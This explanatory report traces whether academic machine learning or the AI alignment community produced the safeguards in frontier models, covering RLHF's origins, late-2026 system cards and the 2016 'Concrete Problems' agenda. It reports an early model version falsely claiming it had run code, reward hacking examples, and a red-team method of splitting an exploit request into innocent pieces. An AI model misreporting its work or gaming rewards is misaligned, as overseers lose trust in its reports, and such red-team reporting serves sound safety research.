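# Which research community produced the safeguards in frontier AI models

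## Current safeguards and the communities that claim them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the term covers Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The companies that build these models use safeguards, which are techniques and practices that prevent, detect or measure harmful behaviour. Two research communities get credit for these safeguards. One is academic machine learning, which had spent years studying how learning systems fail, how they leak data and why they are hard to explain before companies sold chatbots. The other is the AI alignment community, which formed around the concern that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

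The disagreement is clearest over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. On one account, the alignment community invented it. In a 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them on those companies' safety teams, trained game-playing agents using people's choices between clips of play. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes that paper as "introducing RLHF". On the other account, the paper applied an old idea to newer neural networks. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say it "popularized" the method. They trace the method to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want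 from what they do, and cite machine-learning work that used it as early as 2007.

Lambert's own account also starts before 2017, with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned its behaviour from a model of those scores. The participants in this debate therefore agree on the dates, but they disagree about whether the 2017 work was new enough to be called an "invention", and whether it matters that the people who did it were worried about losing control of AI.

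### How a company trains a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to continue text from the web and other sources. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. Lambert shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with pretraining only, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had received further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

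That further training is called fine-tuning or post-training. In its simplest form, the developer collects good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Lambert's example is a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F.

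Nobody can write down a rule that defines a good answer to a question, so RLHF learns one. People compare outputs, usually in pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising too hard against it produces outputs that score well without being good. When another model supplies the comparisons or critiques instead of people, they are called AI feedback.

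Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF can favour confident errors that fool people, because its reward model learns what people approve of. RLHF also failed to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Classifiers placed around the model are meant to catch what RLHF misses. A classifier sorts its input into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It can be a whole language model that reads the conversation, or a probe, which is a much smaller program that reads the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text.

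### Safeguards in use in late 2026

A system card is a company's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two names. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos, which is for vetted users. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and has since described the protections on a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

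| Safeguard | What it does | An example in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | Trains the model towards outputs that people, or models standing in for them, prefer | Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection" |
| Written principles | Set out in words the behaviour that training should produce | Anthropic fine-tunes Claude towards the values in its published constitution |
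| Jailbreak defences | Keep a disguised request from getting help that the developer forbids | OpenAI trains refusals into the model and adds classifiers around it |
| Red-teaming | Searches deliberately for inputs or situations in which the system fails | Anthropic contracts outside firms to attack Fable 5.1 |
| Data filtering | Removes material from the training data before the model learns from it | Anthropic filters its data with deduplication and classification |
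| Interpretability tools | Translate a model's internal activity into something people can check | Anthropic compares what Mythos 5.1 writes with readouts of its activations |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm | OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 for cyber, biological and chemical risk |

These entries overlap, as the blocks on hacking with Fable 5.1 show. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier. Their combined outputs determine whether the system blocks the conversation. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and the probe uses the same internal signals that interpretability researchers study. Anyone who credits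 "the jailbreak defence" to one community therefore needs to specify which part they mean.

Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks) and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, they got an exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the decisive steps. OpenAI relies more on automation, and for GPT-5.6 it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It has also kept working on the model itself. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

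Companies use dangerous-capability evaluations to choose which other safeguards to add; the evaluations themselves don't change the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and none of them "High" for AI self-improvement.

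Interpretability is the newest kind of safeguard listed here. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces an English description of a model's activations at a given word. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run anything. The tool's description of the activations at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

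Data filtering is the hardest entry to classify. Anthropic lists its filtering methods in its account of training without tying them to safety, and deduplication is routine data cleaning. OpenAI connects its data more closely to safety, listing the composition of its pre-training data among the places where it improved Astra's alignment. Researchers have also proposed removing dangerous knowledge through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular data, knowledge or abilities.

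The September list still applies to the newer pair of models Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in the training summary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between a guarded public model and a more permissive one.

### The two communities

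Academic ML safety is research on robustness, reliability, privacy and interpretability published at machine-learning, language-processing and security conferences, usually without reference to catastrophic risk. It has no founding institution. It developed in university departments and company laboratories, and its conferences include NeurIPS (first held in 1987), ICML and ICLR. Some researchers want to know why a network that recognises a photograph fails on a nearly identical one. Others want a medical or driving system that people can rely on, or need to keep a model from revealing the records in its training data.

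The alignment community is easier to date. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Much of the early argument took place on blogs and then on the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The more technical Alignment Forum followed in 2018. Private philanthropy paid for a large part of the work, above all Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By the late 2010s the community's members also had a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell and safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. They shared a belief that the worst outcomes from AI lay ahead and that someone should prepare before the dangerous systems existed.

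The two communities now mix constantly. Anthropic's September card includes hacking tests from ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy developed with several universities and AI companies. It also includes a covert sabotage test from Redwood Research and draws on outside testing by METR, both alignment organisations. The critique of RLHF by Casper and colleagues could be credited to either community, depending on whether membership is defined by affiliation or by subject, because most of its 32 authors list university addresses but the paper is about AI alignment.

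The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University wanted to count papers on AI safety, but found no accepted standard for what belongs in the field, so it wrote its own definition. The definition includes work on robustness to malicious inputs, explainability, bias and alignment with human intentions, and excludes most research on privacy as well as research agendas. ETO says the definition is broad by design and asks readers to treat its figures as estimates. The figures are less useful for deciding which community deserves credit, because the definition merges the two communities and leaves out most work on privacy, one of the academic community's main subjects.

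### Groups that a two-way contest leaves out

Language-processing researchers had spent decades studying how to represent and generate text, and how to evaluate the results, before either community had chatbots to make safe. Anthropic still uses one of their tests, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which a team at New York University built to detect social stereotypes in a model's answers.

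That benchmark belongs just as much to the field of AI ethics and fairness, which has had its own conference, FAccT, since 2018. Its researchers study harms that have already happened, such as discrimination in lending or policing, and many of them regard talk of future catastrophe as a distraction. It would be inaccurate to count them as part of either of the two communities.

AI developers took the practice of paying people to attack a system before an enemy does from computer security, and the term "red team" from both computer security and the military. Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to weaponise and how easy it is to find. Security engineers rate software flaws in a similar way.

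Content moderators may be the most neglected of these groups. Social media companies were writing usage policies, hiring reviewers and training classifiers to catch abuse well before ChatGPT. Anthropic calls the classifiers around its models "Trust and Safety", the name those companies gave their moderation departments. Its standard test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and moderators also divide their work by policy area and language.

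Product teams decide what users encounter. Without a system prompt (text the company places ahead of every conversation), the model behind Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests in that test. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt included safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. A few paragraphs of product text removed about nine-tenths of the failures. Products also generate test material, and OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests from real use.

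### Why people argue about credit

People use attribution to argue about where money and talent should go next. A funder who believes that the alignment community produced RLHF and what followed has a reason to fund more research motivated by catastrophic risk, including research that looks speculative today. If academic machine learning supplied the methods and would have developed the safeguards anyway, the same money may do more in university laboratories. A graduate student choosing a supervisor faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. Both inferences assume that whoever was productive in 2017 will be productive again, though the problems have changed a good deal since then.

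Lambert writes that RLHF made the success of ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race that many in the alignment community regret. Anyone who claims RLHF as an alignment achievement also has to accept some of the blame for that race.

Three kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Citations show which earlier work a technique's developers acknowledged. Careers, co-authorship and funding show who did the work, where they trained and who paid them. Counterfactual reasoning can only estimate how much later a safeguard would have arrived if one of the communities had never existed.

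## Who counts as a member of each community

Nobody can count citations, careers or grants for either community without first deciding who belongs to it. Neither community keeps a list of members, so writers on the subject fall back on indirect signs. Five are common:

- Employer: a university department or general research laboratory counts towards academic machine learning, and an alignment nonprofit or a company's alignment team counts towards the alignment community.
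- Stated motive: the researcher says that concern about an AI catastrophe led them to the work, or gives some other reason.
- Publication venue: academic researchers publish at peer-reviewed conferences, while many alignment researchers have posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.
- Funding: academic grants come mostly from governments and general science funders, and alignment grants from Open Philanthropy and similar donors.
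- Social network: this covers how someone entered the field, who trained them and whom they work with.

The signs of membership can conflict. In a comment on the forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one reader pointed out that serious AI venues rarely accept a paper unless it shows that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon. A doctoral student who worries about extinction but needs publications therefore has good reason to write an ordinary-looking robustness paper, and readers can't infer that worry from the venue. The same reader noted that "AI safety" has an older academic meaning with its own funding, such as the University of York's work on safe autonomous systems and the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The phrase on a grant or a CV is therefore weak evidence of which community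 a researcher belongs to.

### Two published rules

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish two groups that studied language models. Because the groups used similar methods, Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by their lead authors, as they explain in a footnote. One group includes authors who entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the alignment community associated with it. The other includes authors with close ties to the interpretability researchers at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language processing. The paper also quotes Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, who suspected that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social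 network".

The rule is explicit, but it classifies alignment researchers by how they entered the field and language-processing researchers by the ties they have. Someone who came in through an alignment programme and then attended ACL meetings for five years meets both criteria, and someone who came from computer vision may meet neither. Saphra and Wiegreffe also belong to the older language-processing tradition, so the rule comes from one side of the dispute.

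In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, drew the boundary differently. He compared academic work with "EA safety", meaning work associated with effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and it supplied much of the alignment community's funding. Leech counted the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, independent researchers, and organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute as EA. He guessed that perhaps a third of EA safety work happened at universities, and he counted that third as EA to avoid counting it twice.

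Leech's rule therefore excludes the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley from academia. This suited his purpose of finding a lower bound on what academics contribute, because leaving out their most safety-minded centres kept the bound low. Using the rule to divide credit would give universities too little.

### Eight researchers

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor of statistics and computer science, is hard to assign to one community under any rule. He earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, a machine-learning researcher, and has helped to organise workshops and reading groups on alignment, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from a Singapore conference on AI. The publication index ML Anthology lists his 2024 papers under ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three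 years for his students to work on robustness, value learning and other topics. A robustness paper written on that grant would count as academic work by its venue but as alignment work by its funding. His other funding came from Schmidt Sciences, a general science funder outside effective altruism, which made him a fellow in 2023 and lists OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among his former employers. Since 2024 he has also run Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research, lists him as a mentor on its site.

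Dan Hendrycks earned his doctorate at Berkeley and now directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded in 2022. The survey *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, published on the alignment community's forums that year, listed the centre beside CHAI and David Krueger's university laboratory, so the community did not exclude researchers for working at a university. In 2023 Hendrycks also became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, for a salary of $1 and no equity (SCAI, *Dan Hendrycks*, 2025). His centre's newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would intensify competition between developers, and he told TIME that the warning still stood after he joined. He too held a 2023 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, which credits him in *Community Perspective* with methods used in state-of-the-art models.

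Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman both moved from New York University to Anthropic in 2022, so the employer test puts them in the same community, although they came to AI safety by opposite routes. As an undergraduate, Perez found the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, and then read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines more capable than people. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* reports that he later considered postponing a doctorate to start a robotics company, but chose the doctorate after a call with one of the charity's advisers. Although the charity is describing its own success, it is clear enough that Perez was worried about AI before he became a researcher. He wrote his thesis on undesirable behaviour in language models and went on to lead adversarial robustness work at Anthropic.

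Bowman was an established professor of language processing when he turned to alignment. He had helped build widely used tests of language understanding, and he co-wrote the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. If Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule were extended beyond interpretability, it would put Perez in the alignment community and Bowman in language processing, even though they joined the same company in the same year.

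Nicholas Carlini trained in computer security at Berkeley. At Google he became known for breaking other people's defences and for showing that language models leak their training data. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and continued to work on machine learning and security together. Chris Olah has worked at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He published much of his best-known work in the online journal Distill and on Anthropic's website, so the venue test is of little use for classifying him. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The term was originally a technical label, and people only later used it for a community.

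Russell and Yoshua Bengio were leading figures in AI long before either spoke about catastrophe. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook in the 1990s and founded CHAI in 2016. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In 2020, Leech listed both men among influential researchers who supported safety work, but said such support was often only verbal. Bengio became more involved in 2023, when he began to write at length about losing control of AI, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer designs.

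The table applies the five tests to all eight. "Academic" includes general research laboratories at companies such as Google. Anthropic counts as an alignment employer because its founders created it to focus on the safety of advanced AI. Counting it as an ordinary technology company would change four entries in the employer column.

| Researcher | Employer | Stated motive | Venue | Funding | Social network | Where the label changes |
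| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Academic, then both (2024) | Both | Academic | Both | Both | By test and over time |
| Dan Hendrycks | Academic, then alignment (2022) | Alignment | Academic | Both | Both | By test and over time |
| Stuart Russell | Academic | Academic, then alignment (2010s) | Academic | Academic, then both | Academic, then both | By test and over time |
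| Chris Olah | Academic, then alignment | Alignment | Mostly neither | Company salary | Alignment | By test and over time |
| Sam Bowman | Academic, then alignment (2022) | Academic, then alignment | Academic | Academic, then both | Academic, then both | By test and over time |
| Ethan Perez | Academic, then alignment (2022) | Alignment | Academic | Both | Alignment, then both | By test and over time |
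| Nicholas Carlini | Academic, then alignment (2025) | Academic | Academic | Company salary | Academic | Only when he changed employer |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic, then both (2025) | Academic, then alignment (2023) | Academic | Academic, then both | Academic, then both | By test and over time |

Seven of the eight researchers are academics if judged by venue, and seven belong wholly or partly to the alignment community if judged by the motives they state today. Most of them meet the membership tests of both communities, though several did so only from mid-career. The eight are prominent people whom both sides like to claim, so these proportions would not hold for either community at large, but prominent people wrote many of the papers in dispute.

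### Motive or content

Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone accepted one test as decisive. The two serious candidates are the researchers' motives and the technical content of the work, regardless of who did it.

Buck Shlegeris, who later led the alignment organisation Redwood Research, argued in a comment on Leech's post that motive matters. He wrote that alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. He guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Motive also affects credit more directly. If Perez would have founded a robotics company without the alignment community's books and advisers, that community deserves some credit for the papers he wrote instead.

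One problem with classifying researchers by motive is that they can claim a motive when it brings in funding. In a discussion of the post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes imagined a donor endowing a professorship in "AGI safety", where AGI means AI with general abilities like a person's. He suspected that universities would take the money, continue their professors' existing work, and add the phrase to press releases and CVs. Conference reviewers create the opposite incentive, so a researcher may sound more worried in a grant application than in the paper the grant funds. Shlegeris's argument also concerns the control of future systems far more capable than today's. Even if he is right about those, people with no interest in catastrophe could have built most of the defences around current models.

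One argument for defining membership by the content of the research is that a safeguard works equally well whatever its inventor was worried about. Leech gave the example of robustness, which people will try to improve whether they care about safety or usefulness, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very useful. He also pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the topics that interest alignment researchers without mentioning AGI or alignment. Anyone can also check a paper's content by reading it, without guessing at the author's state of mind.

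But defining membership by the content of research puts almost no limit on who counts. Another commenter on Leech's post observed that universities employ many people to study animals, and some of what they learn is useful to animal welfare, but nobody would call animal welfare well funded on that basis. Content also doesn't distinguish the two communities where they use the same methods, which is why Saphra and Wiegreffe turned to authors' backgrounds.

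The content test shows which earlier work a safeguard builds on, while the motive test helps explain why someone did the work when they did and whether anyone else would have. Neither test can settle credit alone. Labels based on either test need a date, because people's work and motives change.

Without a definition of membership, inverse reinforcement learning is hard to assign to one community. The method infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior, so it is closely related to learning from human preferences. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Pieter Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004 to train a system to imitate an expert. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues recast it as a game in which a robot has to learn what its human partner wants, and presented it as a way to align machines with human values.

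All three papers are academic if classified by employer. Leech listed inverse reinforcement learning (2004 to 2016) among academia's contributions, although his headcount had excluded CHAI, Russell's centre. If he had applied the headcount's rule to the list, the 2016 paper would have counted as the alignment community's. Labelling Russell by his present reputation would move the 2000 paper there too, leaving academic machine learning with only the 2004 paper. It is more sensible to label each author as they were at the time of writing, which makes the 2000 and 2004 papers academic and the 2016 paper the work of boundary-spanning researchers.

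## The 2016 agenda written across both communities

Dated labels help less with a research agenda that six people published in June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine-learning system could do harm its designer never intended, reviewed earlier work on each and proposed experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old.

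The employer test classifies all six as academics, but their other ties complicate that result. In an Open Philanthropy blog post with the same title as the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the six were friends and technical advisors of the funder. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, supported Christiano. Amodei and Steinhardt went with Karnofsky to meet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

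Because of that meeting, Amodei knew the alignment community's oldest organisation before he began his career in machine learning, the field the paper was written for. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he had spent only about a year and a half in the mainstream field before the paper. Yet he said he moved from biophysics because he wanted to understand intelligence by building parts of it, and didn't mention risk as the reason. This makes the paper hard to classify by how its lead author entered the field.

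### How the paper came about

Amodei was dissatisfied with both communities. In a conversation published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, he told Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, that machine-learning researchers had studied several of the problems, but in scattered papers that rarely referred to one another and often dealt with a single application. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and found them thought-provoking but too far from systems that anyone could build. A year later he told Wiblin more bluntly that alignment writers discussed utility functions and incentives so abstractly that their assumptions went unexamined, while machine-learning researchers thought AI safety meant fearing that machines would rise up against their creators. His own worry had come from speech recognition, where a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could do "terribly"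 on a British or Indian accent.

Olah, who sat at the next desk, remembers the paper as "a kind of political project". In a conversation Anthropic recorded with its co-founders, he said the aim was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

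The acknowledgements show that the draft and its ideas circulated widely. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave detailed feedback. The acknowledgements also list the prominent machine-learning researchers Jeff Dean and Ian Goodfellow, Karnofsky, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for discussions and comments.

### Accidents in place of superintelligence

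Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal could destroy humanity. Amodei and colleagues wrote instead about "accidents", in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by cause. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check the system against it often enough. Even with the right objective, the system may do damage because it has learned too little or from poor data.

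Their running example was an office-cleaning robot:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Reward hacking: it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it has to decide what to throw away without asking the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it uses factory-strength chemicals in an office.

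None of the listed problems requires a superintelligent robot. Amodei told Baum that Bostrom's scenarios were what these same problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that the 2016 paper "operationalized" the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. That description fits three of the paper's five problems, because Roytburg and Miller match side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight to particular worries about superintelligence, but not safe exploration or distributional shift.

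The paper set itself apart from the alignment community, which it called the "futurist community". Its section on related efforts gives that community one entry, alongside one for engineers who had formally verified the US aircraft collision-avoidance system. The paper credits Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with work on how AI could learn human preferences, and MIRI with studying some of the paper's own problems "at a more philosophical level", but adds that neither had focused much on modern machine learning. It cites academic work on accidents in the main text, under each problem. This arrangement suited a paper meant to win over machine-learning researchers, but it understates the debt to the alignment community, whose work the main text also draws on for several of its problems.

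### Where the five problems came from

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers had covered the list unevenly. They wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift had a sizable body of prior work. Side effects and reward hacking had less, as did scalable oversight, though the gap there was smaller.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and pointed readers to two existing surveys. Engineers usually hard-coded safe behaviour, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too near the ground. That works only when the designers can list every danger in advance. Amodei told Baum that this part of the paper mainly summarised earlier work.

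Distributional shift has an even longer history, and some of the tools the paper recommends come from econometrics papers of 1949 and 1950. Suppose a model learns from inputs $x$ with distribution $p_0(x)$ and is then used on inputs with distribution $p^*(x)$. If the relation between inputs and correct answers is the same in both settings, the developer can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. But when the two distributions differ greatly, a few examples carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. The developer also cannot test the assumption that the relation has stayed the same, so the model may fail without warning. The paper's own suggestions concern what an agent should do once it detects unfamiliar conditions, such as looking for more information before acting.

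On side effects, the paper cites an informal 2012 discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. One remedy is to penalise the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the world's current state and its starting state, but an agent with that penalty would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. Penalising the difference from what would have happened had the agent done nothing avoids this problem. However, doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a heavy box.

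*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, tested for this problem with small grid-based games. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a hidden score deducts ten points. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible reward but badly on the hidden scores that measured side effects and similar failures. None of the seven kinds of safeguard now on frontier models depends on an impact penalty, so this line of work has so far produced only tests and proposals.

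Of the problems in the paper, reward hacking has the most varied origins. The paper cites an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. It also cites advertising systems that enlarge popular adverts, making them more popular still, and Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It draws too on theoretical work about "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward. That work came partly from the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI and partly from university researchers.

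Amodei soon encountered an example in a boat-racing game, where an agent scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. The paper had also warned that a learned reward function might give absurdly high scores to some unusual outputs. Developers who use RLHF still have to guard against this weakness in their reward models.

Scalable oversight has the clearest link to a current safeguard. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed that an agent should see its true reward only some of the time and learn to predict it for the rest. One experiment it suggested was to have an agent learn Atari games from a small number of reward signals. According to a footnote, the discussion "draws heavily" on an essay from Christiano's blog. The paper also cites a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues, who had already tried a version with direct human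 feedback. Amodei described the 2017 preferences paper, which he and Christiano wrote with colleagues, as work on reward hacking and scalable oversight.

### Reception

Researchers on both sides welcomed the agenda. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had criticised talk of AI's dangers as too vague for scientists to work on. "It's the right people asking the right questions," he said, though he added that time would tell about the answers. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had called for researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people, in a paper that Amodei and colleagues cite.

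Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called *Concrete Problems* a milestone, and Karnofsky wrote that it showed the kind of research Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund. Neither was a detached judge, since Krakovna had commented on the draft and Karnofsky was a friend of four of its authors. MIRI's newsletter called the agenda "very promising". A month later, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) set out another machine-learning agenda, which also covered how to limit a system's side effects. MIRI (2016) then announced that it would split its time between this agenda and its older theoretical work. Taylor led the new agenda and had discussed *Concrete Problems* with its authors, so it is hard to tell which plan influenced the other.

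Amodei told Wiblin that by mid-2017 only some of his colleagues at OpenAI accepted this work as safety research. Others saw it as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI, and he acknowledged that these colleagues might turn out to be right.

A more fundamental objection came from AI ethics. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. For safe exploration, they used the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, which resembles a technical problem called "absent supervision". But Uber's managers could already review drivers' behavior and rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe described an IBM cancer adviser that had cost a Texas hospital $62 million. It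 learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records, and no doctor ever trusted it enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. They argue that companies sometimes knowingly accept harm to other people, whereas the 2016 definition of an accident assumes a well-meaning designer. This is partly a complaint about scope, since Amodei and colleagues had called privacy and fairness important but left them to others. The Uber case is harder to answer, because a better oversight mechanism does nothing if managers ignore it. Dobbe (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

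### Naming problems and originating them

*Concrete Problems* reports no experiments or working method, so any claim that it originated something has to rest on its ideas. Its authors claimed little originality; in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) said that machine-learning researchers had already thought "quite a bit" about most of the problems.

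Reward hacking is the agenda's best candidate for a new idea. The evolved radio, the advertising loops and wireheading were already known, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that they had common causes beyond careless design, such as a goal that the system's sensors can only partly observe. Researchers could study those causes directly, so grouping the cases under one name was a modest theoretical contribution as well as a convenience.

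The case for side effects is weaker. When Leike and colleagues listed the source of each problem in their games, they cited a 2009 work for distributional shift and a 2014 survey for safe exploration, but credited side effects to Amodei and colleagues. Armstrong had discussed the idea four years before that 2016 paper, which acknowledged his work, and a well-known survey can be cited for ideas it only compiled.

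Olah now thinks the five problems were "not really the right problems" and that the paper mattered as a way of building consensus. He co-wrote it and has little reason to play down its technical content, so his view carries some weight. The effect of that consensus is harder to establish. Krakovna, Legg and Laurent Orseau commented on the draft and then helped to write *AI Safety Gridworlds*, but they were already interested in safety.

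In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) asked Amodei why anyone needed to promote such work, since companies might do it for their own benefit. Amodei replied that safety research is more beneficial in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. His argument is plausible for side effects, which were still rare in the simple systems of 2016, but less convincing for distributional shift, which was already a problem for any company whose speech recogniser failed on a customer's accent.

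## What counts as an origin: fine-tuning on human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, is the paper at the centre of the RLHF dispute. In it, Christiano and Amodei tried out part of the agenda of *Concrete Problems*, published a year earlier. Whether the 2017 paper introduced RLHF or only popularised it depends on whether a technique originates with the person who first describes it or the person who first ships it, who are rarely the same.

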